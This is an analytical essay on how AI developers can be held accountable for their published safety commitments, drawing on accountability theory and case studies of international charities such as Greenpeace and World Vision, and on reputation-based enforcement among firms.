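# How AI developers should be held accountable for published safety commitments

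## What AI developers have promised, and three models of accountability

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest. Since about 2023, these companies have published many safety commitments, which are promises to do something, or not to do something, for the sake of safety. Examples include promises to test a model before releasing it, or to hold it back if it proves too dangerous.

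Many of these commitments are voluntary. The developer writes the promise, usually judges whether it has kept it, and often keeps the power to rewrite it, while competing for customers with rivals who may have promised less. Five questions help in deciding how much to rely on such a promise: what did the developer promise, to whom, what could an outsider check, what consequences would the developer face for breaking the promise, and what happened? Scholars of charities and international bodies studied similar questions well before AI developers published safety commitments, because those organisations also make promises to people who have little power to enforce them.

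### Kinds of commitment

Some commitments are pledges to a government. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would put new AI systems through internal and external security testing before release. Other commitments appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they test models for severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a risk threshold. In the April 2025 version of its framework, called the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability only once it had safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

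A resource pledge specifies how much a developer will devote to a goal. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Mission statements are the broadest kind of commitment. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages another's affairs to put that person's interests first.

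*Accountability, Strategy, and International Non-Governmental Organizations* (Brown and Moore, 2001) observes that the terms between two parties can be general or exacting, and can concern either results or the activities that should produce them. A mission statement concerns a result, in the most general terms. A resource pledge concerns an input, and its exactness is of little use to an outsider who does not know the total from which the developer calculates the share. A safety framework mostly concerns activities, so a developer can follow it fully and still release a model that does great harm because the tests missed something, or break it without harming anyone.

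### The parts of a safety framework

A framework starts from a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer expects severe harm to become possible. Developers tend to define it by what the model would enable someone to do. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

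Nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed that line, since the decisive experiment would be to let novices build a weapon. Developers instead ask the model questions about laboratory procedure, have experts try to coax dangerous answers out of it, and run trials in which people attempt harmless versions of the task. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. The developer's own employees usually decide what the scores imply about the threshold.

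If the model has crossed the threshold, the framework requires a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a system that monitors accounts for misuse, or security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone must also judge how much protection is enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

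Lastly, the developer keeps a right to amend the framework. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would say publicly if it did. Such a right is reasonable because testing methods are young and a threshold that seemed sensible may look misconceived a year later. Brown and Moore argue that in development projects, it is hard to set expectations that anyone can be held to strictly while the tasks remain unclear, and that more specific terms become important later, as plans firm up or disappointment erodes trust. But a developer with an unlimited right to amend can turn any breach into a revision by editing the document before it acts.

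### What accountability consists of

Brown and Moore define an actor as accountable when it recognises that it has made a promise and accepts a moral and legal responsibility to "do its best" to keep it. A developer that publishes a safety framework has largely met the first condition. It is harder to tell whether it has met the second, particularly if it describes the framework as a statement of present intentions. A developer can also do its best and still fail, so a broken promise does not by itself prove bad faith.

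On this account, an organisation can be accountable to a purpose without being accountable to any person. Brown and Moore give the example of a charity that regards itself as answerable to the cause of human rights, whatever its funders or clients may want. A developer could take the same view of its mission, but then no particular person would lose a right if it drifted from that mission. Brown and Moore also explain that relationships with actual people matter in practice because a commitment made to somebody creates a party with a stake in enforcing it.

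The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane give a more demanding definition in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). They define accountability as meaning that some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met their responsibilities, and to impose sanctions if they have not. They add that those who judge need information. An accountability relation thus has five parts: a holder, a standard, information, a judgement and a sanction.

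A simple case has all of these elements. A foundation (the holder) pays a charity to dig forty wells under a grant agreement (the standard). It reads the charity's reports and visits the sites (information), decides whether the charity did what it agreed to do (judgement), and withholds the next instalment if it did not (sanction). Accountability takes its name from a further step, before the sanction. In *Strengthening the Accountability of International Non-Governmental Organizations* (Moore, Brown and Honan, 2003), the disappointed party calls for an account, and a sanction is fair only if the account cannot explain the failure. The charity might explain, for example, that a flood stopped the digging.

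Accountability fails if any part of this relation is missing. Grant and Keohane argue that transparency, which people often treat as a synonym for accountability, is not enough without standards and somebody powerful enough to impose sanctions fairly consistently. They also require that both sides accept the standard and the holder's authority to apply it. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) that a gap in accountability for AI opens either because the parties disagree about who owes an account to whom and by what standard, or because they agree on the terms but the party that owes the account systematically fails to give it. Safety commitments are open to both failures, since a developer may deny that it owes outsiders anything under a voluntary policy and may also be unable to say with confidence what its own model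 can do.

Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which always operates after the fact, from checks and balances, which stop an action unless several parties agree to it. Requiring a regulator to approve every release would be a check, while sanctioning a developer for a bad release is accountability. A sanction prevents harm only insofar as the developer anticipates it. This seems to be poor protection against a catastrophe, after which there may be little left to sanction. A precise safety commitment partly addresses this problem by giving accountability holders an earlier event to judge. Releasing a model without the promised safeguard is a breach on the day of release, even if no one has yet been harmed, and a holder can respond if it is able to see the breach.

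### The principal-agent model

L. David Brown, who wrote about charities, used three models of accountability: principal-agent, representative and mutual (Brown and Jagadananda, *Civil Society Legitimacy and Accountability*, 2005).

The principal-agent model comes from economics. One party, the principal, wants something done, and another, the agent, undertakes to do it. The principal holds the agent to account, and the standard is whatever the principal wants. Economists expect the agent to cheat where its interests differ from the principal's. The usual remedies, according to Moore and colleagues, are to make the agent's actions visible, tie its pay to the principal's objectives, and give the principal a legal right to call on the state if the agent strays. They find the model "distinctly unilateral, and somewhat cynical", though they concede that agents have more power than it suggests.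 No principal can monitor everything, and the agent can use whatever the principal cannot see as it likes.

The model fails when monitoring is too weak to reveal what the agent did. It also fails when several parties could be the principal, which is Brown and Moore's main objection to applying it to international charities. Oxfam, for example, makes promises to its donors when it asks them for money, and later to the people it helps and its partners in the field. When these promises conflict, someone's claim has to come first. Calling one party "the principal" assumes an answer, because the word means the party with the strongest moral and legal claim on the organisation, and this definition provides no way to identify that party.

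Brown and Moore consider several ways an organisation might decide whom to answer to first. A moral argument could favour donors, because they paid, or clients, because the organisation exists to serve them. A court would probably favour whoever had signed a contract. A prudent organisation would put the powerful first, since they can do the most damage, but a charity that exists to give poor people a stronger claim against rich ones would defeat its own purpose by reasoning that way. Brown and Moore conclude that an organisation should choose strategically, balancing these considerations to best serve its mission. In one of their examples, nobody made the choice consciously. A charity's auditors found that a local partner had padded an expense account, and they immediately ended the large children's programme it ran. The programme closed because no other partner was available. Nobody had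 discussed the children, because the auditors' job was to protect the donors.

The objection applies to AI developers with little change. Economists would ordinarily call the shareholders the principal. But a government that has accepted a pledge, a customer with a contract and a person whom a misused model could injure also have claims, and calling the shareholders "the principal" assumes without argument that the shareholders' claims rank higher.

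### The representative model

In the representative model, people who act on behalf of a public are accountable to that public. Voters, members or constituents hold them to account. The standard is a mandate or the duties of an office, and the usual sanction is removal from office. Brown and Moore see this model in campaigning groups. In their view, a group that claims to speak for villagers is accountable above all to the villagers, and may need to bring them onto its board or make them members.

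Grant and Keohane show that the idea of accountability mixes two views of who is entitled to judge those in power. On a participation view, it is the people affected by a decision. On a delegation view, it is the people who handed over the power. National elections satisfy both views, because voters confer power and also live under the results. Elsewhere, the two groups can differ. The World Bank is held quite strictly accountable by the governments that created and fund it, but hardly at all by poor people living near the projects it finances. Officials who call the Bank accountable are right about its relationship with those governments, while critics who say it is not are right about its relationship with the people living near its projects.

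Trusteeship is a form of delegation that matters for AI. An agent is supposed to do what the principal would do, while a trustee uses discretion to serve the purpose of an office. Grant and Keohane point out that judges are trustees in this sense, and part of their duty is to resist the people who appointed them when those people want them to bend the law. A trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served the office's purpose. This discretion also makes trustees hard to hold to account, because a breach of trust is much harder to demonstrate than a disobeyed instruction.

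Representation does not work where there is no defined public. Grant and Keohane remark that if being affected were enough to confer a right to take part, everyone who buys petrol could claim a voice in OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states. No institution lets the people of the world vote anyone out. The model is also weak where the public exists but is distant from those who represent it. Brown and Moore note that large differences of wealth, power and culture separate charities from the poor communities they claim to represent, which makes the charities' duties hard to define and even harder to enforce. A company that says it owes its duty to "humanity" has chosen the constituency to which this model is hardest to apply.

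### The mutual model

Brown added the mutual model because he thought the other two did not fit joint undertakings. According to the summary of his argument in *Experiments in forging NGO accountability* (Brown, Ebrahim and Weisband, 2009), neither principal-agent theory nor democratic representation is adequate where several independent parties have to negotiate and rely on one another to reciprocate. No party in such an undertaking employs the others or has been elected.

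In a mutual relation, all parties hold one another accountable and write the standard together. According to Moore and colleagues, they must share goals, believe they can help one another reach those goals even without an explicit exchange, and value the relationship for itself. Their bargaining power must actually be equal, whereas contract law only assumes that it is. The terms can then be fairly general and open to renegotiation by all sides, and each party may look into what the others are doing. Sanctions are informal, and the main one is the threat to end a relationship that everyone wants to keep.

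Moore and colleagues recount how several large charities that raise money through child sponsorship came close to this. Critical press coverage of their programmes threatened them all, so they drew up common standards of conduct. Some were keener than others, but all of them saw that they had better help write the standards.

Trust of this kind takes long experience to build and can collapse quickly, whether a betrayal is real or imagined. It is also vulnerable wherever a party gains a great deal by defecting. The standard cautionary example is the campaign against "blood diamonds", stones whose sale financed civil war in Sierra Leone. Brown and colleagues count the campaign as strong support for the mutual model, but they also conclude from it that mutual accountability is not enough for a problem like certifying diamonds, and needs a regime of monitoring and enforcement behind it. In discussing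 informal networks of regulators from different countries, Grant and Keohane warn of a different danger, that cooperation among the members can easily become collusion against outsiders. They say diversity among the members guards against this, but a group made up only of AI developers would not be very diverse.

### Customers, shareholders and people exposed to the risk

All this theory was developed for charities and public bodies, whose support comes from different sources than a commercial firm's. Brown and Moore argue that every organisation needs resources and legitimacy, meaning a recognised right to exist and operate. A firm gets both from its customers, because each sale brings in money and is evidence that the firm makes something people value. A charity has to obtain the two separately, because its donors pay for help that other people receive, and the donors' satisfaction is little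 evidence of the help's value. Charities therefore depend heavily on moral capital, the support and authority an organisation has because others judge it faithful to its values.

The firm's position is probably more comfortable for a bakery, but an AI developer's product can harm people who never bought it. Suppose a software company subscribes to a model that writes computer code and is delighted with it, while a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's network. The developer's revenue reflects the software company's satisfaction but not the harm to the hospital, which isn't a customer. High sales can show that customers find a model useful, but they are no evidence about the risk to everyone else.

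Shareholders do not make up for this. Corporate law tilts a firm's accountability towards them, as Brown and Moore note, and they can hold managers to account quite effectively for losing money. But Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm and harms outsiders. Such harm does sometimes end up costing shareholders money, through lawsuits or boycotts, but then the protection comes from the court or the boycott, and shareholders only pass the pressure on to managers.

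People exposed to the risk therefore lack the two most effective ways to influence a company. They cannot vote out its directors, and they cannot withdraw business they never gave it. Lechterman argues that people whom AI treats badly are entitled to demand an account and seek redress, even though they neither designed nor operated the system. That seems right, but it leaves open how they could exercise this entitlement.

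### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identified seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics. They differ in who holds the powerful to account and in what the powerful stand to lose. The table applies them to an AI developer.

| Mechanism | Holder in world politics | Likely holder for an AI developer | Cost of breaking a promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Chief executive and board, over the managers who approve a release | Lost promotion, dismissal |
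| Supervisory | States | A regulator, or a non-profit body that controls the company | Limits on what the company may do, removal of executives |
| Fiscal | Funding agencies | Backers who pay in instalments and attach conditions | Withheld money |
| Legal | Courts | Courts, where a law or contract covers the promise | Fines, court orders, criminal penalties |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Shareholders, lenders and customers | Dearer capital, lost sales |
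| Peer | Similar organisations | Rival developers and research partners | Lost cooperation |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Journalists, researchers, possible recruits, the public | Lost trust and prestige |

Grant and Keohane found that multinational companies are held accountable mainly through the market and their reputations, and that this affects firms with consumer brands more strongly than anonymous ones. When activists attacked Nike in the late 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, the company had not necessarily broken any law, but it had a brand to protect. By that reasoning, a developer with a famous chatbot has more to fear than one that sells its models quietly to other businesses.

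Reputational damage is an unreliable sanction, however, because it can come before the facts are established. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of an oil installation, the Brent Spar, in the North Sea, and alleged that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later admitted that its estimate was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures.

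A published standard gives critics something definite to cite. Brown and Moore describe how campaigners used the World Bank's own policies against it. The Environmental Defense Fund showed that Bank projects in Brazil fell short of the Bank's rules on involving local people, and this influenced how the Bank paid out its funds. Opponents of the Narmada dams in India also used the Bank's resettlement standards against it. These campaigners had no formal authority over the Bank, but they could appeal to the governments that supervise and finance it, which surely improved their chances. Critics who catch an AI developer breaching its own framework have as good an argument, but they may have no one comparable to appeal to.

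### One promise under the three models

Suppose a developer has published a commitment not to release any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon without a filter that skilled testers have tried and failed to defeat. Its new model probably has this ability, but the filter needs three more months and a competitor is about to launch.

Under the principal-agent model, with shareholders as the principal, the promise binds the developer only when keeping it is in the shareholders' financial interest. The board could tie the chief executive's bonus to the promise, and should do so if a breach would cost the company more than a three-month delay. If the delay would cost more, a faithful agent releases the model. If the principal is instead a large customer, such as a government department whose contract contains the sentence about X and Y, it can demand the test results and withhold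 payment. It still depends on the developer's staff to run the tests honestly and report them in full, unless it brings in an independent evaluator, an outside body that examines the developer's models or safety work and reports its findings.

Under a representative model, a public body would enforce the promise. A legislature could write it into law and give a regulator the power to inspect and fine. This would protect the people who elected that legislature, but would protect people elsewhere only by luck. Alternatively, trustees on the company's own board could enforce the promise on behalf of the public at large, though they might disagree with public critics about when to keep it. They might reason that the world will be less safe if a careless competitor takes the lead, so releasing early serves the mission better than keeping the promise. That reasoning could be a pretext, or it could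 be correct. Trustees have discretion so that they can make such judgements, and an outsider would find it very difficult to prove that they had abused it.

Under the mutual model, the two companies would have agreed on X and Y together, and each could inspect the other's tests. The competitor would then be waiting for its filter as well, so the pressure to release early would largely disappear. Only this model reduces that pressure. But the agreement is fragile because each company loses if it keeps the standard alone. A rumour that the other has quietly weakened its filter may be enough to end it. For the agreement to last, the threat of a ruined relationship has to outweigh three months of revenue. The companies might also agree to set X so high that neither ever reaches it.

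None of these models lets the party that made a promise revise it alone. Moore and colleagues compared who may revise the terms in different kinds of accountability relation. A principal has wide scope to revise them, as do both sides in a mutual relation, while neither side of a contract has much. Yet safety frameworks usually let the developer revise its commitments alone. The developer in the example could publish a new version this week in which Y is a filter it already has.

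## International charities and the loss of moral capital

International charities collect money in one country and spend much of it in another, on people the donors will probably never meet. They promise donors that the money will serve the cause, and promise the people they work among that the work will do them good. No international regulator enforces either promise. A charity that breaks one mostly risks its reputation, so charities are a fair test of how well reputation alone can make organizations keep their promises.

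### What moral capital is

The political theorist John Kane, in *The Politics of Moral Capital* (2001), defines moral capital as moral prestige "in useful service". He borrows the distinction between wealth, such as money in a drawer, and capital, which is wealth invested for a return. Likewise, a charity's good name becomes moral capital when the charity uses it to raise donations, recruit volunteers or get a hearing from a minister. Kane wrote mainly about politicians, but his definition also covers organisations and causes.

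On this account, an organisation declares that it serves certain values, and people who care about those values judge whether it is faithful to them and serves them effectively. If they think it does both, they give it respect and approval. A charity can therefore lose moral capital without being dishonest, for example because the wells it digs keep running dry. Kane distinguishes moral capital from popularity, which may have nothing to do with moral judgement and which people usually assume money can buy.

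Moral capital is fragile because it exists only in other people's judgements, which depend on what they can see. But a broken promise does not always destroy it. After the American War of Independence, George Washington vowed never to return to public life, and when delegates asked him to lend his authority to the constitutional convention of 1787, he feared that breaking his vow would ruin his reputation. Kane observes that it did not, because the public could see that he had broken it for honourable purposes. Donors to a charity that works on another continent can rarely judge its reasons so well.

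One charity's scandal can also reduce the moral capital of other charities, even if they did nothing wrong. *The Reputation Trap of NGO Accountability* (Gent, Crescenzi and colleagues, 2014) draws on the work of Mary Kay Gugerty, a scholar of non-profits, who argues that donors who cannot tell good charities from bad ones distrust all of them. These donors then treat news that one charity has deceived its supporters as evidence about the rest. Kane's point that a cause can hold moral capital suggests that a scandal can also hurt other charities by discrediting their shared cause. If a famous aid agency turns out to have lied, some donors may lose faith in foreign aid altogether.

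### The stakeholder dilemma

Hielscher, Winkin and colleagues (2017), in *Saving the Moral Capital of NGOs*, use two simple games to explain why charities struggle to keep this trust. In one, which they call the stakeholder dilemma, a stakeholder such as a donor decides whether to support a charity. If the donor gives, the charity decides whether to honour the support by spending it as promised or exploit it, for instance by spending it on its own comfort.

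| Outcome | Stakeholder's payoff | Charity's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholder withholds support | 0 | 0 |
| Stakeholder gives, charity honours the support | 1 | 1 |
| Stakeholder gives, charity exploits the support | -1 | 2 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last decision. Once the charity has the money, it gets 1 by honouring the support and 2 by exploiting it, so it exploits. The donor can foresee this and expects -1 from giving and 0 from withholding. The donor therefore withholds, and both sides get 0 when they could each have had 1.

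A promise alone doesn't change these payoffs, so it gives the donor no reason to reconsider. A penalty greater than 1 for exploiting the donor would reduce the charity's payoff from exploitation to below 1, so honouring would become the better choice. The donor can foresee this, and gives. The charity therefore has a selfish reason to arrange its own punishment, since the threat of it raises the charity's payoff from 0 to 1. Because only the charity can exploit anyone, it can solve the problem without waiting for its rivals, for example by signing a contract that lets the donor reclaim the money.

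The penalty has to be larger if exploitation often goes unnoticed. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed 4 for the expected loss to exceed 1.

A small extension of the game also shows how a scandal at one charity can reduce giving to others. Suppose that some charities would honour support out of conviction, but the donor cannot tell which. If the donor thinks 60% of charities would do so, the expected payoff from giving is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2, and giving is worthwhile. If a scandal lowers that estimate to 45%, the expected payoff becomes 0.45 minus 0.55, or -0.1, and the donor stops giving to every charity, including the honest ones.

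These figures illustrate only a direction, because Hielscher and colleagues' payoffs are ordinal, meaning they rank the outcomes but don't measure how far apart they are. If exploitation were worth 10 to the charity, the ranking would be the same, but the sanction would have to exceed 9. "Greater than 1" therefore means only "large enough to make exploitation the worse choice", and a charity or its donors can't use the model to work out how large that is.

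The game also has only one round, whereas many donors give every year. A donor who is cheated can punish the charity without anyone's help by never giving again. The charity then chooses between a payoff of 1 every year and a payoff of 2 once, followed by nothing. It does at least as well by honouring the support if it values a payoff next year at least half as much as the same payoff this year. If exploitation were worth 10, that fraction would have to be at least nine tenths. Repeated giving can therefore largely substitute for a formal penalty, provided that the donor finds out about the breach.

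### Refusing money as a signal

A charity can also try to show in advance that it is trustworthy. Hielscher and colleagues give the example of Amnesty International, which refuses government money for its research and campaigns. They interpret the refusal as a costly signal, an action that persuades because an untrustworthy organisation would find it too expensive to copy.

Refusing government grants is better evidence of a human rights group's independence than saying it is independent. A group willing to soften its reports in return for grants would lose what it wanted by refusing them, while an honest group loses some income but gains the trust of people who need impartial reports. Refusal also means that Amnesty's leaders would have less to gain from pleasing ministers, even if they became less scrupulous, because a government cannot threaten to withdraw a grant it never made.

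Outsiders can check this promise fairly easily, since large donations show up in accounts. Greenpeace, the environmental campaign group, makes a similar promise. *INGO Report 2014*, by Greenpeace's performance and accountability manager Loveday Redgate (2015), lists financial independence from political and commercial interests among the group's core values. In 2014, fundraising brought in €292 million of Greenpeace's €297 million income and accounted for €107 million of the €293 million the group spent, more than a third. Some of that spending would have been necessary under any policy, but it gives an idea of what relying on the public's donations costs.

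The signal covers only one kind of exploitation, though. A charity that takes no government money can still exaggerate its achievements to its supporters, and may be tempted to do so because it depends more on them.

### The competition dilemma

In the other game, two charities compete for the same donors, and each decides whether to keep a standard, such as honest fundraising, or lower it. A charity that exaggerates its results may attract donations that would have gone to a more honest competitor, but if every charity does this, donors become cynical and all the charities suffer. The first number in each cell is charity A's payoff and the second is charity B's.

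| | B keeps the standard | B lowers the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the standard | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A lowers the standard | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the standard, A gets 4 by lowering its own and only 3 by keeping it. If B lowers the standard, A gets 2 by doing the same and only 1 by keeping it. Lowering is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept the standard.

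A promise by one charity does not help here, even if it is sincere and enforceable. If A binds itself to the standard, B can choose between payoffs of 3 and 4, and takes 4. A is left with 1, which is less than it had before the promise, so the remedy that works in the stakeholder dilemma would leave a charity that adopted it alone worse off.

A sanction greater than 1 on every charity that lowers the standard does work. A charity that lowers the standard then gets less than 3 if its rival keeps it, and less than 1 instead of 2 if its rival lowers it too. Keeping the standard is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both charities keep it and get 3. Each has a reason to accept a penalty on itself as long as its rival faces the same one. This is close to the mutual model of accountability, but it relies more on the penalty than on goodwill.

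A voluntary code binds only the charities that sign it, and the rest remain free to take the payoff of 4. Repetition can help, as it does with donors. Two charities can both maintain the standard if each would permanently lower its own after the other did, and if both value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But they have to notice each other's breaches, which is much harder among hundreds of charities than between two.

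High standards also may not always put a charity at a disadvantage. Amnesty's refusal of government money presumably attracts some supporters. The competition dilemma fits best where donors cannot see a standard or do not care about it, because the charity then takes on the burden of meeting it and gets no credit. A system for handling complaints from people in poor countries may well be such a standard.

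### The INGO Accountability Charter

Hielscher and colleagues use the INGO Accountability Charter as their example of a collective solution. International non-governmental organisations (INGOs) wrote this code for themselves in 2005, and a working group of members revised it in 2014. *The Accountability Charter* (2014) contains ten commitments, including independence, transparency, ethical fundraising and participation. These are so broad that a charity could claim to honour most of them almost regardless of what it did. The reporting system makes them more definite. Members submit reports on a common template, which includes an item on feedback and complaints, and an independent panel reviews each report and publishes its comments.

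Greenpeace was a founding member of the INGO Accountability Charter. The Charter panel's *Improvement Analysis Greenpeace International* (2014) found that 13 of 20 national and regional offices monitored the handling of complaints, but rarely under a written policy. The panel's *Improvement Analysis Greenpeace International* (2015) counted 17 of 28 offices with a complaints policy. Hielscher and colleagues give a lower figure for 2014, almost half. The panel also remarked that Greenpeace had been "once again unable" to complete a policy for the whole organisation, and that it looked forward to speedy progress.

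That is a mild response to a repeated failure. In the competition dilemma, the sanction has to exceed the gain from lowering the standard, and a polite letter seems unlikely to do much harm to a charity with an income of nearly €300 million. The letter probably matters mainly because it is published, so a journalist or a large donor could use it. The panel also depends heavily on what members choose to tell it. Redgate states that no external assurance provider audited Greenpeace's report, although independent auditors examined the finances of Greenpeace International and all the national and regional offices.

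The process seems to have had some effect. The panel noted in its *Independent Review Panel Feedback to Greenpeace Report 2014* that Greenpeace had taken some recent criticism on board. By November 2016, the charter's organisation had renamed itself Accountable Now. In Accountable Now's *Greenpeace Report Feedback Letter* (2016), the panel cited Greenpeace International's external complaints policy as an example of progress. The panel was still commenting on Greenpeace's reports in October 2019, according to Accountable Now's *Greenpeace International Independent Review Panel Feedback* (2019).

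It is hard to tell how much of this Greenpeace would have done anyway, because it was already reorganising itself in 2014 and set up a new unit for performance, accountability and learning as part of that. Charities that sign an accountability code may also already care more about accountability, so a convincing test would compare members with similar charities that never joined. The counts for 2014 and 2015 aren't directly comparable, because one concerns monitoring and the other concerns policies, and the number of offices differs. A written policy is also only a first step, and the figures don't show how many people complained or whether Greenpeace put anything right.

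### Why donors can punish and beneficiaries mostly cannot

Greenpeace dealt with its money troubles differently. After what Redgate calls a "foreign exchange incident" in 2014, it created the post of global finance director and appointed someone with 20 years of experience in the finances of international charities. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because making one appointment is much simpler than setting a policy for dozens of autonomous offices. Still, the difference fits a pattern that scholars of charities often describe, in which donors' concerns come before everyone else's.

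*Reconceptualizing the Accountability of INGOs* (Hengevoss, 2022) reviewed 50 articles on the subject. Critics in this literature argue that charities compete for funds and face no international legal regulation, and so put the demands of donors and national authorities ahead of those of beneficiaries, the people they exist to help. The reason is that beneficiaries have less bargaining power. A donor can stop paying and an authority can impose a legal penalty, but a beneficiary usually has nothing the charity needs to survive.

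The stakeholder dilemma changes when a beneficiary takes the donor's place. A donor who expects exploitation can refuse to take part and lose nothing. A villager who expects a badly built well will probably accept it because it is still better than no well, and the charity can then report another village served. If the villager refuses, the charity can build in another village and lose little. Refusal therefore hurts the beneficiary more than the charity, and hardly works as a sanction.

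Complaints systems are meant to fill this gap. They give beneficiaries information and a voice, but the penalty still has to come from somebody else, such as a donor who reads about the complaints and reacts. Hengevoss also reports the argument that listening serves charities' own interests, because those that work closely with beneficiaries identify their needs better, which can make programmes more effective. This incentive is weaker if donors never learn about the improvement.

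Some dispute that beneficiaries are entitled to an account. The philosopher Elaine Sternberg argued in 1997 that accountability is legitimate only where somebody has the authority to demand it, and that an organisation does not owe an account to everything it affects. Coule (2015), in *Nonprofit governance and accountability*, replies that an environmental charity could hardly keep its legitimacy if it ignored its own pollution on the grounds that nature cannot hold it to account. This is persuasive about legitimacy, and Kane would agree that people judge a charity by its faithfulness to its values, but Coule's example still leaves the judging to others. Coule also concludes, from interviews with 23 people at four English non-profits, that leaders who think in principal-agent terms can come to treat accountability as mere compliance with a few powerful parties. The interviews show that this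 can happen, but four organisations are too few to establish how often.

### The reputation trap

A donor's sanction can do harm if it punishes the wrong thing. A charity may work so hard to protect its reputation with funders that it neglects its mission, which Gent and colleagues call the reputation trap. In their account, this can happen even when donors and charities share a long-term goal and nobody is incompetent or cynical.

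Their model, unlike Hielscher and colleagues' games, has many rounds. A charity is either competent or not, and the donor cannot tell which. In each round, the donor decides whether to fund another cycle. A competent charity then decides whether to make an expensive effort to produce a success, meaning a result within the cycle that the donor can attribute to that charity. Only a competent charity that makes the effort can succeed, and even then it sometimes fails. In each later round, a shake-up, such as the departure of a good director, may also redraw the charity's competence at random without the donor noticing.

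The charity's reputation is the donor's estimate, μ, of the probability that it is competent. Write θ for the share of competent charities, π for the chance that effort succeeds and λ for the chance of a shake-up. If competent charities always make the effort, then after each result the donor revises μ as follows:

- After a success, the new estimate is 1 − λ(1 − θ).
- After a failure, it is (1 − λ)(1 − π)μ / (1 − πμ) + λθ.

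Suppose that half of all charities are competent, effort succeeds four times in five, and there is a one-in-five chance of a shake-up. A grant costs the donor 0.4 of what a success is worth, so the donor pays only if the charity's reputation, μ, is at least 0.5. A success raises μ to 0.9. One failure then lowers it to about 0.61, and the donor keeps paying. A second failure in a row lowers it to about 0.29, and the donor stops. If the effort required is small enough, the charity will always make it to avoid losing its funding.

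Concern for its reputation motivates a charity only while the donor is unsure how competent it is. If shake-ups could not happen and the donor knew that a charity was competent, the donor would blame every failure on bad luck and the charity would have no reason to exert itself. Reputation therefore motivates mainly charities that have yet to prove themselves, and Gent and colleagues expect young charities and new partnerships to fall into the trap most often.

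A charity works for quick results that it can take credit for. If those results don't last, it has to choose between its mission and its survival. Gent and colleagues illustrate the problem with boreholes, narrow wells that reach clean groundwater cheaply. A new borehole is easy to count and to credit to whoever drilled it. World Vision, a large aid charity, advertised that it had constructed 809 new wells in 2011. According to one account of its drilling, it counted a borehole as a success if it was wet when drilling ended.

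Many boreholes later fail because the groundwater runs low or the pump breaks and nobody nearby can repair it. Researchers estimated that 40% of the boreholes drilled by various charities in the Afram Plains of Ghana had failed. In a study in Mali, communities were using 41% of the boreholes, and only 10% delivered the minimum flow that the World Health Organization considers acceptable. World Vision, however, reported that about 87% of the wells it had built in the Afram Plains since 1995 still gave an adequate supply in 2012. Groundwater surveys and training for local mechanics would prevent some failures, but they take longer than a funding cycle and require a charity to share the credit with governments and local groups.

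The evidence on boreholes is consistent with the trap but doesn't quite prove it. Boreholes are also popular because they are cheap and help people immediately, so charities might drill many of them even with the most patient donors. In the model, the donor cares only about results in the current round, and the charity gets nothing from a success except its next grant. Gent and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that a charity has to survive before it can pursue any goal. But a donor who values only the current round will reward quick results, so the model explains how such donors distort a charity's work, not why they value only the current round.

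Gent and colleagues' other case is a charity they believe escaped this problem. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, began work in 1999 and needed to build a reputation. It first considered East Timor, but so many agencies were already there that it went instead to Aceh, an Indonesian region where separatists were fighting the government and no other mediator was present. It brokered a truce in May 2000, and its funding rose from 4.6 million Swiss francs that year to 5.8 million in 2001. The truce lapsed in January 2001, and a fuller ceasefire, signed in December 2002, collapsed the following May. Gent and colleagues describe the agreements as relatively durable in one place and as having failed to produce durable results in another. This inconsistency suggests that it is hard to judge whether a five-month ceasefire served the charity's mission even with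 hindsight, which donors don't have when they decide on next year's grant.

Hengevoss describes a similar distortion in financial reporting. Donors often judge charities by the share of spending that goes on administration, and a charity can improve this figure by cutting the staff who check whether its programmes work. More transparency would not help, because the charity would publish more of the figures that donors already reward.

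Gent and colleagues suggest longer grants instead. They compare a charity on a yearly grant to a member of the US House of Representatives, who faces voters every two years, and one on a longer grant to a senator, who can take political risks because the term is six years. They acknowledge that longer grants weaken accountability. A charity with five years of secure funding has time to train mechanics and return to see whether the pumps still work, but a donor who chose badly must wait five years to withdraw the money.

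## Chemical makers, nuclear operators and corporate emissions targets

Disappointed customers can go elsewhere, as cheated donors can stop giving to a charity, but customers usually know more about what they are getting. Economists have long argued that the prospect of losing repeat business can make a firm keep its promises even where no court would enforce them. Whether it does depends on how much the firm would gain by breaking a promise, how likely anyone is to notice, and how much the firm would lose.

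### When a good name is worth more than a breach

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed a market in which only the threat of losing customers' trust enforces promises. Managers in their model care only about money, and customers cannot judge a product's quality until they have bought it. A firm can therefore sell a cheap product at the price of a good one. It earns more for one period, but then every customer learns what it did and never trusts it again.

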